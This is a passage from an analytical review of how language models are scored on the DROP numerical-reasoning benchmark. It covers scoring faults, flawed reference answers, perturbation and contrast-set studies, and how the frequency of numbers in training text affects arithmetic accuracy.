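| MTMSN | BERT-Large | Counts, or signs and a calculator | 75.88 | 79.99 |
| NeRd | BERT-Large | Writes a program | 78.33 | 81.71 |
| TASE | RoBERTa-Large | Counts, or signs and a calculator | 80.42 | 83.62 |
| NumNet+ | RoBERTa-Large | Counts, or signs and a calculator | 81.52 | 84.84 |
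| People | – | – | 94.09 | 96.42 |

The ranking follows the strength of each system's language model more closely than its method of calculation. NumNet+ scored 17 points more than NumNet, and the most obvious difference between them is that NumNet+ uses RoBERTa-Large. Showing NumNet which numbers were larger, instead of just linking them all, added only 3 points on the development set. GenBERT's small language model also partly explains its low rank. Geva and colleagues found that a version of MTMSN with BERT-Base scored 72.8 on the development set, almost the same as GenBERT's 72.3.

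Much of the rise from 68 to 85 therefore probably came from better reading, which would make sense because DROP is mainly a reading test. So the rise is weak evidence of a better grasp of numbers. The comparison is not controlled, since the systems also differ in other ways. For example, MTMSN had a special method for answers with several spans and scored 53.4 on them, compared with GenBERT's 24.2.

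NumNet+ scored almost 12 points below people, and its shortfall from a perfect score was about four times theirs. Al-Negheimish and colleagues nevertheless describe the leaderboard's best scores as close to human performance.

### Scores of general language models

General models take DROP zero-shot or with a few worked examples, and write the answer as ordinary text without a separate calculator.

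The first results were poor. Brown and colleagues reported an F1 of 23.6 for GPT-3 with no examples and 36.5 with several. The higher score was slightly above that of BERT (32.7), which could only copy spans from the passage. Three years later, OpenAI reported 80.9 for GPT-4 with three examples, which put it between MTMSN and NeRd.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has reported DROP scores for most of its main models since then. In the next table, the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, come from LLM Reference's *DROP* page (2026), which collects results from developers' own reports. The later figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026). A base model has had only pre-training, not the further training that turns it into an assistant.

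| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, base | 3 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, base | 1 | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, base | 1 | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, base | 1 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, base | 1 | 87.9 |

The finished R1 scored higher, at 92.2. Scores from prompts with three examples are not directly comparable with scores from prompts with one, but all six scores in the table lie within 1.2 points of each other. DeepSeek treats scores that differ by 0.3 or less as equal. If it used the whole development set of 9,536 questions, chance alone could move each score by about 0.6 points either way.

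DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 28.3%, but their DROP scores differ by only half a point. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also has almost the same DROP score as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although it uses 49 billion parameters for each token and Flash uses only 13 billion. DROP can no longer show much about progress among models of this strength.

DROP still separates smaller models. LLM Reference lists three base models from IBM's Granite 4.1 family, all tested with five examples, which scored 66.0 with 3 billion parameters, 72.4 with 8 billion and 78.6 with 30 billion. Written reasoning can apparently make up for some of the difference in size. OVHcloud, a French hosting company, reports 83.8 for Olala v1.0 mini, a 7-billion-parameter model that was given no worked examples but could reason at length before answering. That is about one point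 below NumNet+, which was trained on DROP.

As of 20 November 2026, LLM Reference listed seven DROP results, all from DeepSeek, IBM and OVHcloud, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The list omits DeepSeek-V4, so a missing score is only weak evidence that a company has stopped using the test. DeepSeek's use of the test is more informative. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* includes DROP in a table comparing base models, but its headline results are for agents that write code and do office work.

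### A scoring fault on Hugging Face's leaderboard

Some published DROP scores were far too low because of how evaluators ran and scored the test. Hugging Face added DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found within three weeks that most models had an F1 below 10. Models that did well on the leaderboard's other tests should have done well on DROP too, but only a few did.

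In one example, the reference answer was 10. The model wrote "10", left a blank line, and then went on to invent another passage, beginning with the word "Passage:" and a sentence about a census in 2011. DROP's scoring code handled this output as follows:

1. It split the text at spaces and hyphens. There was only a line break between "10" and "Passage:", so they stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, including the colon.
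3. It tried to rewrite each piece as a decimal number. This worked for the reference answer, which became "10.0", and for "2011", which became "2011.0". It did not work for the piece that contained both "10" and "Passage".
4. It later turned the line breaks into spaces, which finally separated "10" from "passage", but too late for "10" to become "10.0".

The code then looked for "10.0" among the model's words, found only "10", and gave the correct answer a score of zero.

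Even if the number had matched, the score would have been low. Hugging Face lists seven different words in the processed output, so one match would give a precision of 1/7, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.25. The extra words were there because of another fault in the testing program, which ended a model's output only at a full stop. Better models could get lower scores as a result, because a good model that had picked up the format of the worked examples would give its answer, start a new passage, and continue to the end of that passage's first sentence.

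The same rule cut off decimals, so a model that was about to write 12.25 had to stop after "12". Researchers at Zeno, working with Hugging Face, studied the output of five models and found that none had got a single decimal answer right. This result does not show that the models could not handle decimals, because the testing program had never let them write one.

Hugging Face tried rescoring the outputs using only the text before the first line break. The new DROP scores correlated with the models' results on other tests, as expected, but this method could not restore the missing decimals. In 10% of cases the reference answer was a decimal and the model had written the correct beginning, and many other outputs might also have ended in the middle of a number. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. That would have taken a lot of computing time, since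 the original leaderboard update had used eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP.

The testing program followed DROP's official scoring code closely, so a proper repair needed a new version of the code. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote one. The line-break fault probably did little harm in 2019, because the models of that time produced only an answer.

These faults are not known to affect DeepSeek's scores, since DeepSeek uses its own testing program. But they show that a DROP score depends on details that most reports leave out, such as when the model has to stop and how the evaluator extracts its answer. Differences of a few points between companies' scores may reflect these details.

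### Rechecking 250 questions

Scores also depend on which reference answers are accepted. Geva and colleagues reported 72.3 for GenBERT on the development set with the official rule, which accepts the answer of any worker who checked a question. Al-Negheimish and colleagues accepted only the main worker's answer, and GenBERT scored 67.6. The difference of almost 5 points seems to depend on whether the score allows for disagreement among workers.

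Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for faulty questions in fifteen older tests, including a random sample of 250 questions from DROP. They found fault with 47 of the 250 (19%). They removed 41 because the question was ambiguous, contradictory or too open-ended to have a definite set of answers, and corrected the reference answer for the other 6.

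In one passage, a battle ended on 29 September and three men were executed on 10 October. The question is how many days after the battle the executions took place. The reference answer was 12, but the correct answer is 11. Another passage describes a trade fair held from 17 to 22 November. The reference answer for its length was 5 days, the difference between the dates, but the fair was open for 6. A model that answered either question correctly would have received no credit for it.

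Vendrow and colleagues tested 24 models available in January 2025, giving them no worked examples. They told the models to think step by step, except for those that reason by default. The models made an average of 28.4 errors on the original 250 questions and 6.6 on the 209 that remained after the cleaning. The error rate fell from 11.4% to 3.2%, so about three quarters of the apparent errors came from faults in the test.

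The table shows the number of errors that some of the models made on the 209 questions.

| Model | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 0 | 0% |
| o1, medium effort | 2 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 6.2% |
| Mistral Small | 25 | 12.0% |

With so few questions, small differences in score may be due to chance. Zero errors in 209 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%, so o1 at high effort may be no better than o1 at medium effort. The difference between o1 and Mistral Small is much too large to be due to chance.

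Some of the remaining errors involved simple sums. One question was how many points both teams scored in the second half of a football game. In the passage, the score is 12–7 at half-time and 33–7 at the end, so the answer is 21. GPT-4o mini answered 18, the value of three touchdowns without the extra point that followed each one. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 33, the winning team's total for the whole game. Three other models answered 19, 20 and 24. The numbers are small and common, so the models probably had trouble working out which points to count, though 19, 20 and 24 could also be mistakes in addition.

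### What the recheck could miss

Vendrow and colleagues gave each of the 250 questions to several strong models and inspected a question only if at least one model disagreed with the reference answer. This saves a lot of work, because wrong reference answers and unclear questions usually cause disagreement.

The method misses any faulty question on which every model gives the reference answer. That could happen if all the models read an ambiguous question the same way or had seen DROP's published answers in their training text. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their count of faulty questions as a minimum. They confirmed by hand that every remaining model error was real, but the models may also have made mistakes that matched a wrong reference answer and so counted as correct.

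The cleaning may also have made the test easier. Some of the questions removed as ambiguous may have been hard questions with one best answer, which models could have got wrong. For the questions they kept, Vendrow and colleagues added valid alternatives to the accepted answers, often after seeing the models' answers. This is reasonable when the alternative is "one" for "1", but it requires more judgement when the answer is a phrase.

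Finally, the answers were marked differently before and after cleaning. GPT-4o decided whether each answer to the original questions meant the same as the reference, while the researchers themselves listed the accepted answers for the cleaned questions. If GPT-4o was too strict, the original error count would be too high and the improvement would look larger than it was. These problems make the three-quarters figure uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain most of the fall from 28.4 errors to 6.6.

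### Choosing the first event instead of the second

One DROP question asks which event happened second, the Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. The treaty came later, but nine models chose the blockade, including DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several of them wrote that the blockade had happened first and then gave it as their answer.

Vendrow and colleagues tested whether this pattern was general. They had GPT-4o write 50 more passages and questions of the same form, and asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two events. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small got more than 85% of these 100 questions wrong. Many other models got at least 25% wrong, although the median error rate on the cleaned DROP questions was below 3%.

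The pattern therefore came from DROP, but DROP supplied only one example. The figure of 85% describes artificial questions that all have the same form, not questions from DROP.

A model that could not tell which event came first would be right about half the time. To be wrong 85% of the time, a model has to work out the order and then consistently choose the wrong event. The models' written reasoning supports this, since it often put the events in the correct order, so the errors are not evidence that the models failed to understand dates. The models probably overlooked the word "second" and answered the more familiar question of which event happened first. If so, a model can compare dates correctly and still give a wrong answer on DROP.

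### What an F1 near 90 can distinguish

Based on the recheck, a competent model should score roughly 91% on the original DROP. The average model made about 22 more errors on the 250 original questions than on the 209 cleaned ones. If all the extra errors were on the 47 faulty questions, the average model still matched the reference answer on about 25 of them. A model that did equally well on the faulty questions and answered the other 203 correctly would match the reference answer on about 228 of the 250.

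DeepSeek's base models score 88 to 89, only 2 or 3 points below that. The estimate is rough because it comes from a small sample, and because Vendrow and colleagues marked answers as right or wrong, while F1 gives partial credit. But it suggests that models near 90 could easily differ by one or two points because of how they happen to answer faulty questions.

The human score of 96.42 on DROP, which seems to contradict a limit of about 91, came from DROP's own designers, who knew what kind of answer the workers tended to give. Scores well above 91 are possible because many ambiguous questions have a most natural reading and the official score accepts any of several workers' answers, but some of the extra points come from matching the workers' habits. A model fine-tuned on DROP can learn the same habits, such as answering "5" when an event runs from the 17th to the 22nd.

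A score near 90 is far above what GPT-3 or NAQANet could reach, and a model that achieves it must be able to find the right numbers in most passages and do simple arithmetic on them. It is less clear that the model must also be able to put numbers in order. The keyword search by Wallace and colleagues found 1,565 questions with comparisons or superlatives in the development set. If a model answered every other question correctly but guessed on these, with a 50% chance of being right on the 477 that offer two options and a 25% chance on the rest, it would still score about 89%.

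Current models that reach 89 on DROP almost certainly get most of its ordering questions right. They lose some points on faulty questions, and if those account for most of the missing points, few are left for failures to order numbers. The low error rates on the cleaned sample also support this. We cannot tell from the score whether the models compare the numbers or rely on the surrounding words.

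## What happens when DROP questions and passages are altered

A model that works out its answers from the question and passage should fail without the information it needs, and should change its answer when the relevant facts change. Al-Negheimish and colleagues removed information from DROP by scrambling questions, cutting them short and swapping passages. Gardner and colleagues edited questions and passages so that the correct answer changed. Both groups tested models fine-tuned on DROP before 2022. Later tests of large language models make similar alterations, but seldom to DROP itself.

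### Scrambled questions

Al-Negheimish and colleagues took 6,848 questions from DROP's development set. Of these, 5,850 have a number as the answer, and the other 998 are comparisons, which they found by searching for words such as "larger". They tested six published models, five of which scored between 73 and 80 on the unaltered questions.

One question asks how many years a population took to fall from 10,000 to about 1,100. With every word shuffled, it begins "10000 for from years to decrease it population about 1100". The researchers also tried a milder change, shuffling blocks of three words, and separately showed the model only the first few words. The table gives the F1 scores.

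| Model | Original | Blocks of three shuffled | All words shuffled | First five words | First three words | First two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 45.7 | 41.9 | 37.2 | 19.5 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| MTMSN | 78.0 | 72.9 | 50.0 | 22.8 | 12.0 | 6.1 |
| NeRd | 79.0 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 25.7 | 15.4 | 8.7 |
| GenBERT | 73.3 | 69.0 | 55.8 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| TASE | 79.2 | 71.8 | 34.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 8.6 |
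| NumNet+ | 79.8 | 73.8 | 45.6 | 22.5 | 11.7 | 4.3 |

Picking two random numbers from the passage and subtracting one from the other gives the exact answer 1.8% of the time, so even TASE did far better than chance on fully shuffled questions. The number of numbers in the passage made little difference. When the researchers divided the questions into four groups, from passages with at most 12 numbers to passages with more than 23, NeRd scored between 58 and 65 and TASE between 29 and 39, with no clear trend.

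Al-Negheimish and colleagues had expected scores close to chance, because shuffling a question's words can destroy its meaning. But a short question often keeps most of its meaning. Someone who sees "years", "population", "decrease", "10000" and "1100" can guess what the question was, and swapping the two population figures would not change the number of years between them. Word order matters more when a question compares one team's longest field goal with another team's shortest, because the shuffled words no longer show which team goes with "longest" and which with "shortest".

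Nobody appears to have measured how many shuffled DROP questions people can answer, which we would need to know to interpret the scores. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) provide the nearest human baseline in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. They shuffled passages instead of questions, and used SQuAD and RACE (a set of multiple-choice exam questions). From each dataset, they took 20 questions that BERT-Large had answered correctly, and counted a question as solvable if a person could still find a reasonable basis for the answer.

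People could solve 70% of the SQuAD questions and 75% of the RACE questions when the words were shuffled within each sentence, compared with 70.5% and 85% for BERT. When the words were shuffled across the whole passage, people could solve 40% and 30%, compared with 53% and 75% for BERT. A sample of 20 can be off by about 20 percentage points, so only the gap on RACE with the whole passage shuffled is clearly more than chance. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that BERT was using clues in RACE's answer options. People could almost never restore the original word order, even when they could solve the question.

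These results make it likely that people could answer many shuffled DROP questions too, since a shuffled question of about 12 words is easier to understand than a shuffled passage. The table also shows that the models used much of each question's content. NeRd scored 61 when all of a question's words were shuffled, but only 26 when it was given just the first five words in their original order. The scores are good evidence that NeRd made little use of grammar, but not that it ignored the question.

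TASE and NumNet+, which both use RoBERTa, had the largest drops in performance. They may have relied more on grammar, or the strange text may have disrupted them more.

*Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) reports that shuffling all the words in the facts supplied with a question also had little effect on large language models, which are much stronger, and suggests that they may restore the order internally. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they restore it exactly. In its test, models given scrambled fixed expressions, which have one conventional word order, often explained the meaning correctly but got the order wrong.

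*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics. Models had to extract the answer to a problem from written reasoning with its words shuffled. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, they scored 62% to 90% with the shuffled words but less than 3% with random words in their place. Extracting an answer from finished reasoning is easier than solving the problem, but the result shows that words carry a lot of information even without their order. A high score on shuffled text is therefore poor evidence that a model is weak.

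### Questions cut short

Showing only the start of a question removes much more information. The first five words of the population question are "How many years did it", which give the unit of the answer but not the event. Given only the first five words of each question, NAQANet kept 43% of its original score and the other models kept between 26% and 33%.

Models get some of the remaining correct answers by guessing common ones. The five most frequent answers are the same in DROP's training and development sets and cover almost 20% of the data. Given two words, NeRd was exactly right on 17.8% of the questions whose answer was among the ten most common, but on only 4.2% of the rest. With five words, the figures were 30.8% and 22.2%, so common answers explain less of that score.

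The models also scored higher on passages with fewer numbers. Given five words of the question, NeRd scored 32.8 on passages with at most 12 numbers and 19.0 on those with more than 23. TASE and MTMSN showed similar declines. Al-Negheimish and colleagues attribute this to the number of calculations a model has to choose from. A passage with 12 numbers has 66 possible pairs to subtract, while one with 24 has 276. A question that begins "How many years" narrows the choice to pairs of dates.

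A person forced to answer would use the same clues, and these models could not decline to answer. The scores show that a model can answer up to a quarter of these questions correctly without most of their wording, but not that it ignores that wording when it is present.

### Swapped passages

Al-Negheimish and colleagues also kept the questions intact and replaced the passages with a random passage from the same set, the sentence "This is a sentence", or one unrelated passage from the test set for every question. Scores fell to between 8 and 17, and most of the answers that stayed correct were to comparison questions.

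The next table shows how many of the 998 comparison questions each model answered correctly with the right passage, and what percentage of those answers stayed correct after the swap. MTMSN could not run on the single sentence.

| Model | Correct with the right passage | Random passage | Single sentence | Same unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 635 | 97.8% | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| NeRd | 758 | 72.0% | 72.4% | 71.6% |
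| TASE | 829 | 63.1% | 59.8% | 55.6% |
| GenBERT | 704 | 56.7% | 24.9% | 36.9% |
| MTMSN | 728 | 56.2% | – | 58.2% |
| NumNet+ | 807 | 22.2% | 16.5% | 27.5% |

Many comparison questions name two options, and a model that guesses between them without a passage will keep about half of its correct answers. The percentages therefore need a correction. Suppose a share s of a model's correct answers depended only on the question, and the model guessed on the others. The share r that stays correct is then

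r = s + (1 − s)/2, so s = 2r − 1.

With random passages, s is about 96% for NAQANet, 44% for NeRd, 26% for TASE and 12% for MTMSN. These estimates are rough because they assume that every question has two options and that the model always picks one of them. They still show that NAQANet's 98% is very strong evidence of answering from the question alone, while MTMSN's 56% is weak evidence.

NAQANet lost only 14 of its 635 correct answers when it received random passages. Wallace and colleagues had cited its F1 of 89.0 on two-option comparisons when they concluded that it had learned to compare numbers. If it gives nearly all the same answers without the relevant numbers, that score is almost no evidence that it can compare them. This problem doesn't affect its score of 69.2 on questions about the longest or shortest item, because those answers are numbers it has to find in the passage.

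A model can give the same answer after the swap without relying on a lexical cue. For example, one question type asks whether a county has more people or more households, which anyone who knows what a household is can answer without the census figures. A cue is the more likely explanation for NAQANet, because NAQANet+ named the same age group as both the larger and the smaller.

NumNet+ kept far fewer than half of its answers, so it must often have chosen the wrong option or something that was not an option. Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that NumNet+ depends on the passage because of its graph of numbers. That is plausible, but an irrelevant passage may also have confused the model. The low percentages show that the passage affected its answers, but they don't show that it used the passage correctly.

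GenBERT kept 57% of its answers with random passages but only 25% with the single sentence. A random passage may be another census report in which the same comparison has the same result, and the researchers suspect that such similarities explain the difference.

Large language models have learned more facts than earlier models, so an answer that stays the same when the passage is swapped is harder to interpret. Newer tests therefore check whether a model answers from a passage that contradicts common knowledge, or declines to answer when the passage is insufficient. *HalluLens* (2025) describes one such test, FaithEval, which uses eleven sets of questions, including DROP. When a passage contradicted common knowledge, models often gave the commonly known answer instead of the one in the passage.

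*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one passage that contains enough evidence and another that does not. On questions that need several facts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 73.8% correctly when the passage had enough evidence, and still gave an answer 56.6% of the time when the passage did not. This model could have declined to answer, so answering anyway is a clearer fault than it was for NAQANet. But it is a small model from 2024, and neither test is mainly about numbers.

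### Contrast sets

Removing information shows whether a model can answer without it, while a contrast set tests whether the model answers correctly when the information changes. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a test's creators write these edits themselves, without checking each one against a model, so that the edits don't target one model's weaknesses.

The edits to DROP were a response to patterns in the crowd workers' questions. For example, the answer to a "How many" question is often "2". Questions about which event came first usually follow the order of events in the passage, so a model can often answer them without using the dates. Many questions, especially those on history and census passages, need only one step of reasoning.

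The researchers made three sorts of changes:

- They added steps to questions about history and census passages, following patterns from the football questions.
- They reversed part of a question's meaning, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier".
- They changed the order of events in the question or the passage, or swapped the dates so that the other event came first.

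For example, the shortest field goal in the match report with kicks of 31, 36, 22, 47 and 49 yards was 22 yards. Changing "shortest" to "longest" in the question makes the correct answer 49. A model that ignores that word will get one of the two questions wrong. Swapping dates tests even more closely whether a model uses magnitude, because nearly all the words stay the same.

Consistency measures how often a model gets a whole set right:

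consistency = (sets with every answer correct, including the original) / (all sets).

Researchers wrote 947 edited DROP questions in 623 sets and tested the model MTMSN on them. Its F1 was 79.9 on the original test set and 54.2 on the edited questions. Its consistency, the percentage of sets in which it answered the original and all edited questions correctly, was 39.0%, with an answer counted as correct if its F1 was above 0.8.

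The fall of almost 26 points is strong evidence that MTMSN's original score overstated its ability. Part of the fall could be because some edits make the questions harder by adding steps. Gardner and colleagues measured human performance on four of the other datasets they edited, where people scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower after the edits, but they did not measure it on DROP.

They also sorted 100 of the edited DROP questions by type. MTMSN scored 67.5 on questions with added steps, 53.2 on those with a reversed meaning and 47.3 on those with reordered events. If difficulty explained the fall, the added steps should have lowered the score most, so this pattern fits a reliance on cues better. But only 25 of the questions had reordered events, and even the 20-point gap between the highest and lowest scores could be due to chance.

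The consistency of 39.0% is lower than the F1 of 54.2 but adds little information. Each set has about 1.5 edited questions on average. If MTMSN's success on each question in a set were independent of its success on the others, it would get a typical set entirely right about 32% of the time (0.80 × 0.54^1.5). This estimate is approximate because it treats F1 as the share of correct answers, but MTMSN seems to have been slightly more consistent than its separate scores would predict.

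*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) turns this comparison into a formal measure called relative consistency, the probability that a model with the same number of correct answers, spread at random over the sets, would be no more consistent. In an example with 100 pairs of questions, a model with 65% accuracy and 45% consistency has a relative consistency of 93%. A model with 75% accuracy and 55% consistency is higher on both scores, but its relative consistency is only 37%. Johnson and Marasović recalculated several results from the contrast-set paper but left out DROP because its sets vary in size.

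Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can only expose failure, so even a perfect score on these 947 questions would not prove that a model used the right rules.

### Contrast sets written by a program

The DROP edits took three annotators about 16 hours. Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021), in *Break, Perturb, Build*, automated the work. Their program splits a question into steps, changes one step by a fixed rule, has a language model write a question for the new steps, and calculates the new answer when it can. One DROP question is whether people or households are the smaller group in a county. The program changes "smaller" to "larger", so the correct answer becomes the other group.

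The program produced 61,231 questions from DROP's development set. Most are yes-or-no questions, which the researchers left out when testing TASE because DROP has none. On the remaining 5,000 or so, TASE's F1 was 54.8, compared with 83.5 on the original development set.

Faulty questions account for part of this fall. Crowd workers accepted about 82% of a sample of these questions. TASE scored 65.9 on the accepted questions and 57.3 on an unchecked sample with the same mix of edits, so faulty questions probably lowered its score by about 9 points. Its score still fell by roughly 18 points on the accepted questions.

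TASE's score fell by almost 50 points on questions from which the program had removed a step. For example, a question about a town's adult population excluding seniors became one about its whole adult population. The new question should be easier, but TASE may have learned to calculate whenever a question resembled the original. Awkward wording could also explain the drop, since the program's version was "How many adult population does Cunter have?" UnifiedQA, a T5 model trained on many sets of questions, did at least as well on the shortened questions as on the originals. But it scored close to zero when the program turned a sum into a difference or the reverse.

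Those reversals also suggest that UnifiedQA favoured small answers regardless of the question. When a difference becomes a sum, the new answer can't be smaller than the old one, and UnifiedQA's answers met this condition 67.4% of the time. When a sum becomes a difference, the new answer can't be larger, and its answers met that condition 83% of the time. The gap suggests a bias because a model can meet either condition without calculating correctly.

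Geva and colleagues then added program-written questions to TASE's training data. TASE's score on the program's contrast sets rose from 54.8 to 66.5, and its consistency from 35.7% to 48.9%. But on the contrast sets that experts wrote for DROP, its score rose only from 60.4 to 61.1. TASE had apparently learned to handle the program's edits without getting much better at other changes.

### Revised passages and added numbers

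No published study appears to have repeated the scrambled, shortened or swapped DROP tests on a large language model from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025), which replaced DROP passages with later revisions from Wikipedia's edit history but kept the original questions and reference answers. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to guess which article each passage came from.

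Across 13 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the share of correct answers fell by an average of 22% relative to the original. The falls ranged from 8% for Llama-3.2-3B to 43% for Llama-3.2-1B. On the six other question sets in the comparison, the average fall was between 4% and 13%. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary edits seriously impair the models' discrete reasoning.

The test may not support this. The researchers kept a passage only if at least one question's reference answers still appeared in the revised text. This check is sensible for answers copied from the passage, but many of DROP's answers are sums or counts. If an editor adds a touchdown to a match report, the correct count may change from 2 to 3 while a "2" still appears in the text. A model that counted correctly would then lose credit.

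People checked the revised passages only for SQuAD, where they judged 86% of the examined failures valid. Wu and colleagues do not say how many DROP questions they used. They also counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so a response of "12" could be marked correct when the answer was "2". The 22% suggests that something changed, but it is not a reliable measure of lost reasoning ability.

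Adding irrelevant sentences avoids this problem because the correct answer stays the same. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports such a test on GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and on AIME 2025. Sentences without numbers had little effect on most models. Sentences with numbers lowered the scores of most open models by close to 10% or more, and by 16% in the worst case, while the scores of four commercial models fell only slightly. Extra length alone can't explain the difference between the effects of the two kinds of sentence. The weaker models evidently had trouble separating relevant quantities from irrelevant ones, much as NeRd did with shortened questions and passages full of numbers.

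Another recent paper, *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), rewrites numerals in GSM8K problems without changing their value, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars", and counts a "flip" when a model answers the original correctly but the rewritten version wrongly. The published NumerSense scores don't compare original and rewritten questions in this way. Counting only these flips can mislead, because a model whose answers are unstable will also answer some rewritten problems correctly after getting the originals wrong.

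*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a method called NumEdit, which changes a problem's answer by slightly altering one number. It applies this edit to problems that a model has already solved without writing out any reasoning. A model that has memorized the published answer will tend to repeat it rather than calculate the new one. This test would be valuable for DROP, because the answers to its development set have been public since 2019. NumEdit would need some changes first, because it skips numbers that look like years, and many of DROP's history questions depend on years.

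## How the training text shapes answers about numbers

A language model trained on text alone can learn that a dog has four legs only if some text mentions or implies it, and people rarely have a reason to write this down. People also write some numbers far more often than others. Parts of NumerSense and DROP were public before the tests existed, so a model's training data may include them.

### What people leave out

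*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) defines reporting bias as the difference between how common something is and how often people write about it. Nearly everyone has a head and a spleen, but in about a trillion words of web text, phrases such as "my head" or "her head" appeared 18.9 million times, while the same phrases with "spleen" appeared only 47,216 times. "Murdered" appeared almost five times as often as "hugged".

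Gordon and Van Durme attribute this to people leaving out what their listeners already know. People may mention a man with one leg but seldom "the man with two legs", so a program that took such phrases at face value could conclude that most men have one leg. This example is only an illustration, and they did not count how often the two phrases occur. They also expect the bias to differ between kinds of writing. A children's encyclopedia, for example, may well state that spiders have eight legs.

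Text can also imply a usual count without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two, and "The tree had no branches" suggests that trees normally have some. A model that learns from such sentences could overcome part of the bias.

*The World of an Octopus* (2021) tested this with colours, comparing the colours that models gave for objects with human judgements and with the colours mentioned in text. The models' answers were closer to the text than to the human judgements. Zero-shot models amplified the text's bias by an average of about 5% for objects with one typical colour and 6% for objects with several.

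In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Larger models did better, and the paper concluded that very large models can overcome some of the bias caused by words often appearing close together. People who learn from language alone have a similar problem. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about animals' colours matched the poor information in what sighted people say.

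Findings about colour are only indirect evidence about counts. BERT's default answer of four legs suggests that even a small model can learn a usual count. Reporting bias is a more convincing explanation for why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble with zero.

### Frequent and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested whether models calculate better with numbers that appear more often in their training text. The test requires access to that text, so they used GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, and two smaller models. All three were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English documents.

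The researchers counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile, and how often numbers and units of time appeared within five words of each other. They then wrote 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions, with a first number below 100 and a second between 1 and 50. In a harder version, they replaced "times" or "plus" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from worked examples. They also wrote questions about conversions, such as from minutes to seconds.

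They measured the effect of frequency as a gap:

gap = (accuracy on the most frequent 10%) − (accuracy on the least frequent 10%).

The table shows GPT-J-6B's accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points. For arithmetic, frequency means how often the first number appears in the Pile. For conversions, it means how often the number appears near its unit.

| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
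|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Multiplication written with "#" | 3.1 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 39.6 |
| Addition written with "#" | 7.8 | 18.1 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 82.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Given two examples in the prompt, GPT-J was 77.6 percentage points less accurate at multiplication with the rarest numbers than with the most common ones, so it got at most 22.4% of the multiplications with the rarest numbers right. Even the rarest numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, the model's training text.

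Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to multiply should do about equally well with common and rare numbers. This standard seems too strict, because the most common numbers are probably small or round ones, such as 1, 2 and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. A child who understands multiplication would also do better with them. The researchers acknowledge that such confounders may exist and say they are not making a causal claim. Their comparison of 24 with 23 is better evidence, because the two are almost the same size. GPT-J did more than 20 points better with 24, the more frequent number, but this is only one pair.

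Frequency could also affect the accuracy of a model that actually calculates. Training adjusts a number's embedding when the number appears in the text, so common numbers may have more accurate embeddings. The model could then make fewer mistakes on common numbers even if it applied the same procedure to every number.

Two of the results are hard to explain by recall alone. GPT-J was almost always right when adding the most common numbers, but it was still right about 83% of the time with the rarest. When it converted decades to years, which means adding a zero, the gap between common and rare numbers disappeared once the prompt included enough examples. The multiplication results fit recall much better. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare numbers that are equally hard but differ in frequency, or change how often a number appears in the training text.

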